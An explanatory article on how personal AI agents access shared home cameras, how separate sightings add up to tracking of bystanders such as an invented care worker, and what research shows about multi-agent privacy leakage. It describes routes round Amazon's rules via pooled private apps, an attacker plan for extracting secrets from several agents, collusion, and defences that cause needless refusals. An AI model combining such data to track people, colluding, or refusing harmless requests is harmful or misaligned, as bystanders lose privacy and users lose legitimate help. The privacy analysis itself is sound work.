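# Personal AI agents on shared cameras and microphones: how harmless accesses add up to surveillance, and what limits could apply

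## How do personal AI agents get access to shared cameras and microphones?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user or household and calls other services and devices on its own to complete tasks. These agents order groceries and rearrange calendars, and they can now also look through cameras. The cameras and microphones an agent can reach often belong to a shared sensor network, a set of devices that have different owners or users but share a service or interface. For example, the doorbells on a street form one such network when most of the households have bought the same brand. These devices constantly record bystanders, people who neither own the devices nor control the agent that queries them, such as couriers, cleaners and neighbours walking a dog.

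Many looks through doorbell cameras can reveal where a bystander goes, whom she meets and when she is out, even though a single look reveals almost nothing about her. The concern is greatest under pooled access, where someone can combine the observations available to separate agents or accounts, whether the agents exchange them, write them to a shared memory or use the same provider. How close current products come to pooled access depends on details such as what a permission screen covers and whose server holds the access tokens.

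### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent at 2 p.m. whether anyone has come to the front door since noon. The doorbell is made by Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, and the agent accesses it through Ring's interface for outside developers.

The owner granted most of the permissions before the question was asked, by picking an app in Ring's store and going through an authorization screen. According to Ring's *Understanding How Third-Party Developer Apps Use Your Data*, that screen can list live video, motion events, doorbell presses, recorded clips and device status. The owner chooses which cameras to share and taps a button to agree. Only the primary account owner can do this, according to Ring's help page on the store, so a flatmate with shared access to the same doorbell cannot connect an app to it.

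Ring then sent a one-time code to the developer's server. According to Amazon's *Ring Partner API Documentation*, the server has 60 seconds to trade that code for an access token, a string of characters it includes in every later request to show that it has permission. The access token lasts about four hours. A second token, which lasts about 30 days, lets the server get new access tokens, so an app in regular use can keep its access without asking the owner again.

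When the user asks a question, the agent calls the interface. It can list the devices it may use, pull the doorbell's event history, and download a clip or still image from the moments that look relevant. It can also open live video. Amazon's *Getting Started with Ring Developer Experience* gives a limit of 30 seconds per stream for battery-powered devices and 60 seconds for wired ones. On each call, Ring's servers check that the token is valid and covers the device and the operation, but they don't check what the user asked or who is in the picture. Amazon limits each developer to 100 requests per second, or about 8.6 million a day.

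Ring returns footage, which a model on the agent's side has to turn into an answer, such as that a courier left a parcel at 12:40. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes a service that does this step earlier. Gemini, Google's AI model, writes a short text about each recorded event, and subscribers can search their video history in ordinary language ("When did the dog walker come by?"). If the owner has switched on audio recording, the text can also mention footsteps, breaking glass, screaming or crying, a gunshot and a handful of other sounds, but it leaves out speech. Sound alone does not trigger a description; the camera must first have detected motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle. Dated sentences are far easier for an agent to use than video files, because it can keep thousands of them and search them all at once.

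Since June 2026, Ring has stamped every clip, still and live stream sent through the interface with the device's ID, the app's name and the time. Amazon's *Ring Appstore API Release Notes* (2026) describe the stamp as mandatory and impossible to remove. Amazon's *Ring Appstore Permitted Content Policy* also requires developers to give camera owners easy access to activity or access logs. Owners can revoke an app's access at any time, but Ring warns that the developer may keep and use whatever it has already received. Deleting that data takes a separate request, which Amazon's *Ring Appstore Program Requirements* oblige the developer to honour.

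The courier sees no permission screen and receives no log. The closest thing she has to a remedy is a rule in the same requirements that developers must give the general public some way to report abuse of an app.

### What households can use in 2026

Ring (2026) announced its Appstore in January, for US customers with a Ring subscription. When the store opened that spring, Ring had more than 100 million cameras in the field and around 15 apps, according to AI News' *With its new app store, Ring bets on AI*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, hoped for hundreds of apps by the end of the year. One app watches for falls or changes of routine among elderly parents. Others count customers, detect loitering outside a business or identify birds. Most of these are single-purpose programs and hardly personal agents in the full sense, but they use the same interface an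 agent would.

Siminoff also told TechCrunch that the terms would not permit facial recognition tools or licence plate readers. Amazon's written policy allows some uses of both. Apps may recognise faces that the camera's owner has personally tagged and enrolled, but they may not identify strangers or passers-by, or match faces against social media profiles or government databases. Apps may read licence plates to run a car park, bill a toll, open a gate or track a company's own vehicles.

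The owner alone makes this choice, so tagging a babysitter's face meets the enrolment condition whether or not the babysitter agreed. Elsewhere, Amazon's policy forbids apps to derive personal data about people on video "without explicit consent", but it does not specify whose consent is needed.

Amazon's main provision on pooled access concerns cameras with different owners. An app may not use several customers' cameras to build a profile of someone's movements or to send an alert when a particular person comes into view. The prohibition covers face data, appearance data, shared watchlists and any linking of accounts to get around the rule. As an exception, an app may run otherwise permitted features across one owner's several properties if every camera is under one account and the owner has deliberately switched the feature on.

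It is less certain how well Amazon can police this. Apps in the store go through certification, and those that use biometrics or plate recognition are likely to face a longer review and continued monitoring. But Amazon reviews 90% of submissions in under 48 hours, and once footage reaches a developer's server, Ring considers the developer responsible for its security and use. A developer who secretly matched faces across customers would breach the contract, but would keep getting clips through the interface until somebody noticed.

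Google has gone further in making footage searchable but has been slower to give outside developers access to the search. Akella (2025), in *Bringing Gemini intelligence to Google Home APIs*, announced that developers would get live video, event history, AI descriptions and search of camera history through the Home APIs, the interfaces that connect outside apps to devices in Google's smart-home system. A small group of partners would get access first, and Google's *What's new* page for developers still listed camera history search as "coming soon" that year. The technical documentation covers more basic functions. Google's *Camera device guide for Android* explains that an app with a valid token can open a livestream, read a cached image or wake the camera to take a new one, and Google's *CameraHistory* reference describes an interface for retrieving past events. At its 2026 developer conference,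 Google (2026) presented AT&T as a company already building the Gemini features into its own home-security app. A large partner can evidently get these features, but it is less clear whether a lone developer can use the plain-language search.

Households can already search their own camera history, but only with the most expensive subscription and only through an adult administrator of the home. The search can also use what the assistant knows about people. Release notes from Google (2026) give the example of a user who has saved the nanny's name, Alice. When that user asks a speaker when the nanny came home, Gemini may search the camera history for the face tagged as Alice. Since late May, camera events can also trigger other devices, and the suggested triggers include "Red BMW enters driveway" and a named person getting out of a car. In these examples, the software singles out the nanny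 and the driver of the BMW, who are both bystanders in the sense used here.

Ring's Search Party is different because one person's request starts a search on other people's cameras. When a neighbour reports a lost dog in the Ring app, participating outdoor cameras nearby use image recognition to look for a match in their recordings. If there is a match, the camera's owner receives the photo of the missing dog next to the footage and decides whether to share anything. Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* says that a search ends automatically after a few hours unless the person who started it confirms that the dog is still missing, and that owners can switch the feature off for individual cameras. Consumer Reports found that the feature was on by default.

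Anyone in the United States can start a search, with or without a Ring camera, and Amazon credits the feature with reuniting more than one dog a day with its owner. Wilmot (2026), in *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*, reported that Ring planned to bring it to the UK in October. The feature helps dogs and their owners, but it searches recordings that the person asking has no right to view, and it is limited to dogs because that is what Ring has chosen to look for. Customers seem to have understood this. After Ring promoted such features, the backlash against camera surveillance was strong enough that the company cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, whose AI cameras share footage with law enforcement.

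### Connecting a general-purpose agent

Ring and Google each run a server for developers that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which AI assistants call outside tools, but neither server delivers camera footage. Ring's server, described in Amazon's *Ring Appstore MCP Server*, has two tools, one that searches Ring's developer documentation and one that fetches a document in full. A coding assistant can use them to write a program that streams video from a Ring camera, but the program will not run without an access token, which the developer must obtain separately. Google's server also provides documentation, plus fault diagnostics for companies whose devices work with Google Home.

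An owner who wants to give a personal agent footage from a Ring camera can do so through Ring's partner interface by registering what Amazon calls a private app. Amazon's *FAQ & Certification Best Practices* recommends private apps for uses such as personal integrations and home automation. A private app uses the same interface and account linking as a public one, but it skips certification and does not appear to the general public in the store. A keen amateur could build one with a coding assistant that reads the documentation and writes the code. For now, though, apps can't read video from cameras whose owners have turned on the encryption that Ring began to roll out in September 2026.

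Other companies sell ready-made connections to cameras. Vinkius advertises a connector that it says lets Claude and other agents generate live-stream addresses for cameras from Nest, Google's camera brand, once the user supplies credentials from Google. Seam, which connects device makers with app developers, passes on Ring's motion and doorbell events and lists live video and clip downloads as planned features. Ring's *Data Portability Overview* describes another channel, through which authorized third parties can import a customer's data with that customer's consent.

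### One agent, several agents, several owners

The simplest arrangement is one agent with access to many sensors. Amazon's *Ring API Development Guide* includes a sample app, Watchtower, that shows live video from many cameras on one screen, and an agent could receive the same feeds. They don't need to be pooled because one account already holds them all. A family with four cameras would learn little more this way than it could by scrolling through the footage. A landlord with cameras at a dozen buildings under one account could learn more, and Amazon's exception for single owners fits that case exactly.

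Several agents may also serve one household. Vinkius' *Google Home MCP Server for OpenAI Agents SDK* suggests a chain in which one agent queries the home's devices, another analyses the results and a third writes reports. Each added agent creates another place where a description of the courier can end up, even if the cameras stay the same. An agent that also handles the family's messages may be able to identify her by name.

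In the remaining arrangement, someone combines reports from agents that belong to different owners. For example, one household's agent might report that a woman in a green coat left number 12 at 8:10, and another household's agent might report the same coat at the station at 8:30. None of the products described above offers this as an advertised feature, and Amazon prohibits it for Ring apps, but some existing systems come close.

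Search Party already sends one person's query across many owners' cameras, but it looks for a dog, and the matching runs inside Ring's own system without personal agents. Each match also goes to the camera's owner before it can reach the person searching. Ring's wildfire feature, Fire Watch, pools the images themselves. Owners who opt in send continuous snapshots, with the camera's location and the time, to the non-profit Watch Duty, which may put them on a public map. Sharing stops after 24 hours unless the owner extends it. The snapshots are meant for tracking fires, but they can also show people in the street.

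Private apps offer the shortest technical route. Amazon introduced them in July 2026 with a limit of five Ring accounts per app and now allows ten. A developer can also link ten accounts to the test version of a public app before certification. The accounts can belong to other people, so ten neighbours could each authorize the same private app. One server would then hold tokens for cameras at ten addresses, with no prior review of the software. Using the app to follow a person from door to door would still violate Amazon's rules, which also apply to private developers, but enforcing the ban would depend on the neighbours choosing to comply or Amazon finding out.

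Amazon's content policy governs apps that take data from Ring, but agents could also share information from cameras by messaging each other. One neighbour's agent could read a text description from a Google camera and send it in an ordinary message to an agent next door, without sharing footage or linking accounts. The camera companies would see two households, each asking about its own front door.

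## How do harmless observations add up to a record of someone's life?

Software can turn separate sightings into a record of a person in five steps. It detects that somebody is in the picture, matches that person with sightings from other sensors, sorts the sightings by time, attaches a name, and infers things that no sensor recorded, such as a job, an illness or a relationship. The steps can happen in a different order, and a human can do some of them. For example, a neighbour who reads two logs side by side may match the visitors herself.

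### Six houses on one street

In an invented example, a home-care worker visits six houses on one street every weekday. Each house has a doorbell camera, and each household's agent logs only visitors to that house.

| House | The care worker's visits |
|---|---|
| Number 4 | 7:30–8:00 |
| Number 9 | 8:05–8:50, 13:00–13:30, 17:00–17:30 |
| Number 14 | 8:55–9:25 |
| Number 17 | 9:30–10:15 |
| Number 22 | 10:20–11:05 |
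| Number 31 | 11:10–11:40, but 12:20–12:50 on Wednesdays |

Each household already knows its own row, because she visits somebody who lives there. Together, the six rows give her route to within a few minutes, so anyone who has them knows which front door she will come out of at 10:15. Three visits a day at number 9 also suggest that a client there cannot dress or cook without help and is probably alone between visits. The household at number 4 had no reason to know this. If the logs go back a year and show one daily visit growing to three, they also reveal a decline in health.

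On most days she walks from number 22 to number 31 in five minutes. On Wednesdays she takes 75 minutes, and the camera at number 31 records her coming from the far end of the street, where a clinic is the only building open to the public. The household at number 31 would know from its own log only that she comes late on Wednesdays, perhaps because another client needs more time. Number 22's log makes that unlikely, because it shows her leaving at 11:05 as usual. Neither camera recorded her at the clinic, but the two logs together suggest that she visits it every week.

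### Matching a person across cameras

Home cameras already detect people before they send an alert. Telling whether two images show the same person is harder. A model converts each image into a long list of numbers, and software compares the two lists to get a similarity score. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues, 2026) combines scores from separate models for face, gait and body shape, because face recognition works less well when the picture is small or taken from an angle, and gait recognition needs a suitable stretch of video.

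Within a single day, clothing is the best cue for recognizing someone. But Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* that systems that rely on clothing often fail once people change, and that ignoring clothing makes systems worse at recognizing people who haven't changed.

In the usual test, a system ranks a collection of pictures by their similarity to the person sought, and researchers count how often the top picture shows that person. The system in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) was right 86.8% of the time on one standard collection and 87.7% on another. When people had changed clothes, the system in *QA-ReID* (2026) was right 64.1% of the time on one collection, 42.9% on a second and 86.3% on a third, which is computer-generated. The systems and pictures differ, so comparing the two sets of results gives only a rough idea of how much a change of clothes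 reduces accuracy.

Home cameras have begun to use clothing to recognise people too. In June, *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense* (Hall, 2026) reported that Google was adding clothing cues to its face recognition. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* lists body size and clothing colour among the signals that help when a face isn't visible. 9to5Google was hopeful but wary, since Google had been trying for years to make the feature reliable.

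The cameras in one home share a library of known faces, but each home has its own, so none of the six households' cameras could use another household's library to recognise the care worker. An agent with pooled access would have to match her itself, from images or descriptions. Her uniform would help distinguish her from most people on the street, but not from her colleagues.

Following somebody from camera to camera is harder than ranking pictures, because the system must give a single answer each time. *CoWeave* (2026) tests this on 10,783 occasions when a person came into one camera's view after another camera had recorded them. Four published systems matched between 5.9% and 8.3% of these arrivals to the wrong person, compared with 2.5% for the paper's new system. The most accurate of the four older systems continued the right person's record in 77.8% of cases. In most of the remaining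 cases, it failed to match the arrival to any existing record, which leaves a gap in the person's record but doesn't add their movements to someone else's.

Timestamps can help match sightings to the same person as well as put them in order. If two doorbells are five minutes' walk apart, a woman who leaves one at 8:00 cannot be the woman who reaches the other at 8:01. Tracking software can learn how long people usually take between two cameras and which camera they usually reach next. The system in *ReWorld-Track* (2026) forecasts where and when people will appear, and revises those forecasts as new sightings come in. In its pedestrian test, it still switched people's identities 298 times, compared with 339 for an older system adapted to the same task.

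### How a crowd shrinks to one person

Weak clues can single somebody out because each one removes most of the remaining candidates. Suppose that 20,000 people could be the woman in a set of sightings, and that each of two independent sightings fits 1% of them. The first leaves 200 people, and the second leaves 1% of those 200:

20,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2

With two candidates left, a guess is right half the time. A third similar sighting would reduce the expected number of people who match by chance to 0.02, so anyone who still matched would almost certainly be the right person.

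Real sightings are rarely independent, though. People keep to routines, so someone who is on the street at 8:00 on Monday is likely to be there at 8:00 on Tuesday. The second multiplier should therefore be the share of people fitting the first sighting who also fit the second. If that share is one half, 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 100 people remain, and a third morning at the same spot would rule out few of them.

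Some combinations have the opposite effect. If only one in a thousand of the people on the street at 8:00 also walks towards the clinic late on a Wednesday morning, the expected number of chance matches is 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.2. So two sightings that few people share can identify somebody better than ten sightings of a common routine, though the ten are still useful for learning her habits.

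The popular rule that 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth is unreliable when some traits are more common than others. The rule works if every yes-or-no answer halves the number of people it could be, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, tested an estimate of this kind on 400 datasets and found that its typical error was about 11 times that of their own model, which allows for rare and common traits.

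Four location records can be enough to single out one person among 1.5 million phone users. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of records from that many users in a small European country. According to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?*, the data gave a phone's location only as the mast it was connected to and the time only to within an hour, with a random number in place of the owner's name. The researchers took a sample of users and picked points at random from each person's records until nobody else's records matched. Four points were enough for 95% of the sample, and nobody in it needed more than 11. Half the people were still identifiable when the researchers widened the time to 15 hours or the place to 15 neighbouring masts.

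To identify the person behind one of these traces, someone would still need to know from another source where that person had been on a few occasions. A handful of social media posts could be enough.

Critics objected that people would be harder to single out in larger datasets. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) used three months of data on a million people to model larger populations. They estimated that four points would single out 93% of people among 60 million. With far fewer assumptions, they could only establish a minimum of 22%, so the 93% estimate depends heavily on their model of how people move. Results also vary by place. In Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of users and that more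 points raised this only to about 80%.

Farzanehfar and colleagues also tested a model that ignores geography. When they replaced each simulated person's cluster of nearby places with places picked at random from the whole map, the model overstated how many people were unique. This is the same mistake as multiplying 1% by 1% for two mornings on the same street, as if the two mornings were independent.

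Phone data had one great advantage over camera logs because each phone's number already linked all of its points. With camera logs, software has to make those links, and it makes the errors described above. But a doorbell camera locates a visitor to within a few metres, and there are few people to tell apart on one street.

Identifying someone gets harder as the group grows. In an example from Rocher and colleagues, a technique identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. Their formula predicts that it would identify about 21% in a group of 10,000. Cues as weak as a coat and a time of day may therefore be enough to identify someone among the few hundred people who regularly use a street, but not across a city. Faces remain useful for identification in much larger groups. The same formula predicts that one Google face recognition system, given a single photograph,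 could pick the right person out of the world's population 62% of the time.

### Attaching a name and filling in the rest

A person has to be named only once to be identified throughout a pooled record. Google lets users label a face with a real name or a description such as "mail carrier", and everyone in the household who uses the app can open the face library. If somebody at number 14 labels the care worker's face with her name and the agents pool their logs, her name also attaches to her visits at the other five houses.

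Without a tag, somebody might search for her face in a database. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) explains that such a search can return somebody when the right person is not in the database, or miss a person who is. To limit the first error, most systems reject any match below a set score, but the best cut-off varies with the software, the conditions and the people it is used on. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) connects false arrests to searches in which the top-ranked candidate was the wrong person.

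Yao and colleagues stress that a system can rank known people well and still be poor at rejecting strangers. Strangers also score highly against some enrolled people more often than against others. One of their standard tests sets the chance of accepting a stranger as a match at 1%. If 500 strangers pass the six doorbells in a day and the software compares each of them once with the care worker's record, that error rate would produce about five false sightings, compared with her eight real visits.

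Once the record has a name, a reader can infer much of the rest from ordinary knowledge. Anyone who reads that a woman in a tunic makes short visits to the same six homes every day will guess her job. Farzanehfar and colleagues cite research that used location data to predict people's income, home, workplace, sleeping hours and friends. Popular Science's *Location Data Can Uniquely Identify Cellphone Users* (2013) gave more intimate examples, such as visits to a reproductive clinic, attendance at religious or political meetings, and time spent with an ex.

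Such inferences can be wrong even if every sighting is accurate. The care worker might go to the clinic as a patient or to collect a client's prescriptions, and the logs fit both explanations equally well.

### What sound and text add

In *AI and Spying* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying. A detective who conducts surveillance reports where someone went and whom she met, while one who plants a bug reports what she said. Cameras mostly provide the first kind of information, and microphones can add the second. At number 9, a camera might show the care worker talking on the doorstep for two minutes, while a recording of the conversation could reveal the client's diagnosis, which someone could otherwise only guess from the visiting times. A voice can also help with matching, since identification software can learn how a person speaks.

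Google's camera descriptions include some sounds but not speech. Android Authority's *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (2026) reported improvements to sound detection in June. Even without speech, a log with frequent entries about crying at one address reveals something that a camera without a microphone would miss. An agent that received clips with audio could also transcribe the speech.

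Schneier argues that the need for human listeners and analysts used to limit mass spying, and that AI removes this limit because it can summarise and sort conversations in bulk. Text descriptions make video similarly easy to process. Suppose each of the six doorbells records 30 events a day, each 20 seconds long. In a year that makes 65,700 clips, which would take a person 365 hours, or about nine working weeks, to watch. At 15 words per event, the descriptions come to about a million words, which a computer can search almost instantly. Since the video has already been turned into text, each new question takes almost no extra computing.

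This also lets people search for things that nobody thought important at the time. Schneier's examples include asking where a person was last year and listing every red sedan that used a road in the past month. The person searching doesn't need a suspect in advance, and the software can describe strangers without knowing their names. In December 2025, 9to5Google reported that Home Brief, Google's summary of a household's camera events, had become better at describing people the system didn't recognise.

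But a one-sentence description leaves out most of what was in the picture. "A woman in a navy tunic arrives" could describe the care worker or any colleague in the same uniform. Text makes it easier to find possible sightings of her but harder to tell whether they are all of the same woman.

### How a false match corrupts the record

A matching error tends to spread, because the software compares each new sighting with the record it has built so far. *CoWeave* gives an example in which two similarly dressed people, A and B, walk together past three cameras. At the second camera they arrive side by side, with their backs to the lens, and the software swaps them, filing a picture of B under A. When B reaches the third camera, B resembles the pictures in A's file, so the software makes the same mistake.

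A long record is therefore less reliable than a single match. Among arrivals followed by at least 30 more observations of the same person, the most accurate older system got the arrival and all of the next 30 observations right in only 67.0% of cases. The new system did so in 82.1%.

Small error rates add up even in a short record. The care worker's morning round includes five moves from one house to the next. If 5.9% of such moves led to a wrong match and the errors were independent, about 26% of mornings would contain at least one wrong match. At an error rate of 2.5%, about 12% would. Doorbells may do better or worse than the cameras in the test.

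*CoWeave* also replayed 100 wrong matches to see whether later evidence would correct them. The software corrected none when it treated its files as fixed, but 75 when it could move a picture from one person's file to another's. Of those 75, 69 were still right at the 30th later observation. Allowing these moves introduced errors into only 2 of 200 records that had started out correct. But the software does not change identifications it has already issued. An agent that had passed one of them to a neighbour would have to send a correction, and so would everyone who had forwarded it.

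In the care-worker example, the clinic visit could be entirely the result of one false match. Suppose that on Wednesdays she finishes at number 22 and goes home at 11:05, and a colleague in the same tunic starts at number 31 at 12:20. The colleague has never been inside the clinic, but she parks at the far end of the street and walks from that direction. If the agents treat the two women as one person, their logs will show a 75-minute gap every week, followed by what looks like a walk back from the clinic. The record will then wrongly give the care worker a medical appointment and her colleague's afternoon of work, and leave the colleague out. If the agents exchanged only text, they would have no pictures to check the match against. The women could easily explain the mistake, but they can't see the logs.

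## What changes when several agents combine what each may see?

Checking each agent separately cannot show that a group of agents is safe, because two answers can together reveal something that neither reveals alone. The care worker's clinic visit was a mild case, since one household's log already contained a hint of it. In the extreme case, each agent's information gives no hint of the secret until someone combines it with another agent's.

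### Two bits that reveal nothing alone

Suppose Ana and Ben each toss a fair coin to decide whether to spend their lunch hour in the café or the park. One agent can see where Ana goes, and another can see where Ben goes. The secret is whether they have lunch in the same place.

Let A be 0 if Ana is in the café and 1 if she is in the park, and define B the same way for Ben. The secret S is the exclusive-or of A and B, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Whether A is 0 or 1, S is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

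Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Here:

I(S;A) = 0
I(S;B) = 0
I(S;A,B) = 1 bit

Someone who knows only where Ana was, or only where Ben was, has at best a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether they met, but someone who knows both locations can tell for certain.

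The whole bit can be split into what A reveals and what B adds for someone who already has A:

I(S;A,B) = I(S;A) + I(S;B|A) = 0 + 1

Ben's location is therefore useless to one recipient but decisive for another, and his agent can't tell which recipient is which from its own data. A stricter limit on each agent would not help, since each one alone already reveals nothing about the secret. If ten agents each held one random bit, an inspector could examine any nine of them together and still learn nothing about the secret.

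Real people have habits, so the effect is usually weaker. If Ana and Ben each independently choose the café four days in five, knowing one person's location gives about 0.18 bits of information about whether they met. Knowing both locations gives about 0.90 bits, roughly two and a half times the sum of the two separate amounts. Combined data can also reveal less than the sum, for example when two cameras film the same doorway.

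KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, make a similar distinction in legal terms between cumulative and compositional harms. Two systems with weak security pose a cumulative risk because they are worse than one, but a reviewer could find and fix the weakness in either. In a compositional harm, every step is lawful and necessary to the outcome, yet the chain as a whole breaks the norms of the setting where the information started. Someone who reviewed any single step would be right to approve it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, likewise concludes that step-by-step controls are less effective against composition than against any other kind of leak it covers.

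### An attacker who questions several agents

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies compositional leakage, in which someone learns a sensitive fact by combining answers that each appear harmless. It tests whether agents notice when they are giving such answers.

Researchers divided made-up records among several agents. In one example, the first agent's table links customer numbers to names, the second's links them to purchases, and the third's holds insurance claims. Although no single table shows it, anyone who joins the tables can infer that John is checking himself for a heart condition, since he bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no such diagnosis.

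The study used 119 scenarios, each with a sensitive inference and a harmless one. The harmless inference also required answers from several agents, so agents that refused everything would score badly. The attacker ran on the model Qwen3-32B and received a correct plan for each scenario. For instance, the plan for finding out who had flown to Honolulu at company expense was to get the employee numbers for those flights, then the payment records, then the names and departments, then the approvals. The agents holding the tables ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, and the attacker asked them one question at a time.

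The first defence was ordinary reasoning, in which each agent thought step by step about its own table and decided whether to answer. In a second, which the study calls theory of mind, the agent also saw the questioner's earlier questions and estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted to find out. In a third, the agents shared their histories of questions and answers and voted on each new request, and one vote to block was enough to refuse it.

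| Model answering | Ordinary reasoning | Reasoning about the questioner's aims | Voting with shared histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The first figure in each cell is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed to get the secret. The second is the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

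Under ordinary reasoning, Qwen and Gemini don't seem to have distinguished sensitive requests from harmless ones. Qwen's recorded blocking rate was 31.1%, so the attacker succeeded in 68.9% of sensitive scenarios, the same as the success rate for harmless ones. Gemini's two success rates also match. Many of the recorded "blocks" were therefore probably attempts that failed for other reasons. GPT-5 did distinguish the two, revealing the secret in 29.5% of sensitive scenarios while 63.6% of harmless requests succeeded. The paper's abstract gives a blocking rate of about 39% for reasoning alone, but that figure matches a variant in which Gemini also had the question history and a description of the sensitive combination.

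Reasoning about the questioner's aims stopped most attacks but also made the agents refuse more legitimate requests. The success rate on harmless requests fell by about 12 percentage points with Qwen and 13 with Gemini, but only 2 with GPT-5. GPT-5 also did well with just the history and the description, blocking 92.1% of sensitive inferences and allowing 64.0% of harmless ones without being told to work out what the questioner knew. The same information did not help Qwen, which blocked 29.8% of sensitive inferences.

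Harmless requests succeeded slightly more often under voting than under ordinary reasoning, but voting has other drawbacks. Several agents have to assess each request, and one overcautious agent can veto it. Each agent also needs to see what the others have been asked and how they answered. On the care worker's street, number 9's agent would have to learn what number 14's agent had told people about her, so the defence would itself create pooled access.

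Patil and colleagues also tried letting one agent vote several times. This blocked even more with Qwen (97.1%) and Gemini (92.7%), but harmless questions succeeded only 57.4% and 61.0% of the time, respectively. For those two models, consulting other agents mainly reduced needless refusals. The best result on the study's strictest measure came from Gemini with group voting, where the agents protected the secret and also let the paired harmless question succeed in only 61.8% of pairs.

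The instructions for both main defences named the sensitive combination and explained that having only some of its pieces was acceptable. A household agent would lack this help. Nobody is likely to have warned the agents on the care worker's street that two particular arrival times would point to a clinic.

Patil and colleagues gave the attacker its plan, which made the test harder for the defenders. They did this to approximate an upper bound on leakage, since a real attacker would also have to work out which agents to ask and what to ask them. The bound isn't strict, because a stronger model might follow the same plan more successfully than Qwen3-32B did.

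The study used synthetic tables, not sensor feeds. Employee numbers link the tables exactly, whereas matching people across camera footage introduces errors. The study therefore shows that agents can reveal a secret in pieces when the records match exactly, but it doesn't measure how often neighbours' agents would reconstruct a person's day from camera logs.

### Agents that work in sequence

Agents can also form a chain, like the one that Vinkius suggests for a single home. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model such a chain of N agents. Agent i receives the previous agent's output, adds public input and its own private information Sᵢ, and produces an output Oᵢ. They define total leakage as:

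L = I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N)

This is how much someone who reads only the final output can learn about all the agents' private information. Their theorem assumes that each agent's output reveals no more than a set amount, εᵢ, about that agent's own secret. It then gives a ceiling for the whole chain:

L ≤ 2^(N−1)ε₁ + 2^(N−2)ε₂ + … + ε_N

If five agents each reveal at most 0.1 bits, the ceiling is 31 × 0.1 = 3.1 bits, although the five limits add up to only 0.5 bits. The first agent's limit counts 16 times and the last agent's once. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that the chain amplifies leakage and that controlling the early agents matters most.

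The doubling comes from the way they prove the theorem, however, and their own assumptions give a much lower ceiling. At any stage, total leakage has two parts. One is what the output reveals about the current agent's secret, which is at most εᵢ. The other is what the output reveals about earlier secrets to someone who already knows the current one. That second part cannot exceed what the previous output revealed, because the current agent has no other source of information about the earlier secrets and its own secret is independent of them. Adding up the stages gives:

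L ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N

So the five agents can leak at most 0.5 bits in this model, and the theorem is no evidence that leakage grows exponentially.

This lower ceiling isn't guaranteed to hold for a street of cameras either, because both calculations require the agents' secrets to be independent, and sightings of one person on the same street are not. The model also doesn't cover the case of Ana and Ben. Whether they met is a secret that belongs to neither agent, and the person who learns it has both agents' outputs, while the model's attacker sees only the last output in a chain.

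In tests on chains of two to five small Qwen and LLaMA models, measured leakage rose as the chains got longer. With LLaMA-7B on medical exam questions, the average went from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Training that penalised any link between an agent's output and its secret cut those figures to 0.06 and 0.14. An attacker who tried to guess the secrets then failed 81% of the time against two agents, up from 42%, and 70% of the time against five, up from 21%. The training also lowered the share of correct answers to harmless questions by six percentage points at both lengths.

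These figures are averages of what each agent's output revealed about its own secret, which is an input to the theorem. They don't measure total leakage, so their rise doesn't confirm the doubling. The "secrets" in the medical and financial tests were also things like private prompts and internal routing states. A third test, on the PrivacyLens benchmark, came closer to personal privacy because its secrets included whom the data concerned and who was meant to receive it. In that test, an attacker's success against untrained LLaMA-3B agents rose from 66% with two agents to 75% with four.

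Training only the early agents reduced leakage, but a good deal remained, and training the whole chain worked best. A company could train every agent in a chain it runs itself, but this would be much harder for neighbours whose agents come from different companies.

### Collusion and accidental pooling

Information held by separate agents can be combined deliberately or because of how a system stores and routes data. Two neighbours who agree to exchange everything their agents see about the care worker are colluding. If their agents only write to the same memory, leave entries in the same log or send requests to the same provider, the information may be combined by accident. KC and colleagues point out that harmful chains can form across several companies without anyone intending them.

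Which defences can work depends on whether agents share information by answering questions or through a shared memory. An agent can consider a questioner's aims only when it receives a question. If it has already written "woman in navy tunic left at 11:05" to a shared memory, another agent can read the entry without asking. Separate memories would prevent this, but two owners could still send each other messages.

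Patil and colleagues tested a single attacker who deliberately combined information from honest agents holding the tables. They did not test colluding questioners. If two people split the plan, each would have a shorter, more innocent-looking history of questions, so a defence that tracks one questioner at a time might miss the combination.

*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) comes closer to testing collusion. Its benchmark has 144 cases, 108 with one compromised agent and 36 with two. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) cites work by Biswas and colleagues in which leakage increased with collusion.

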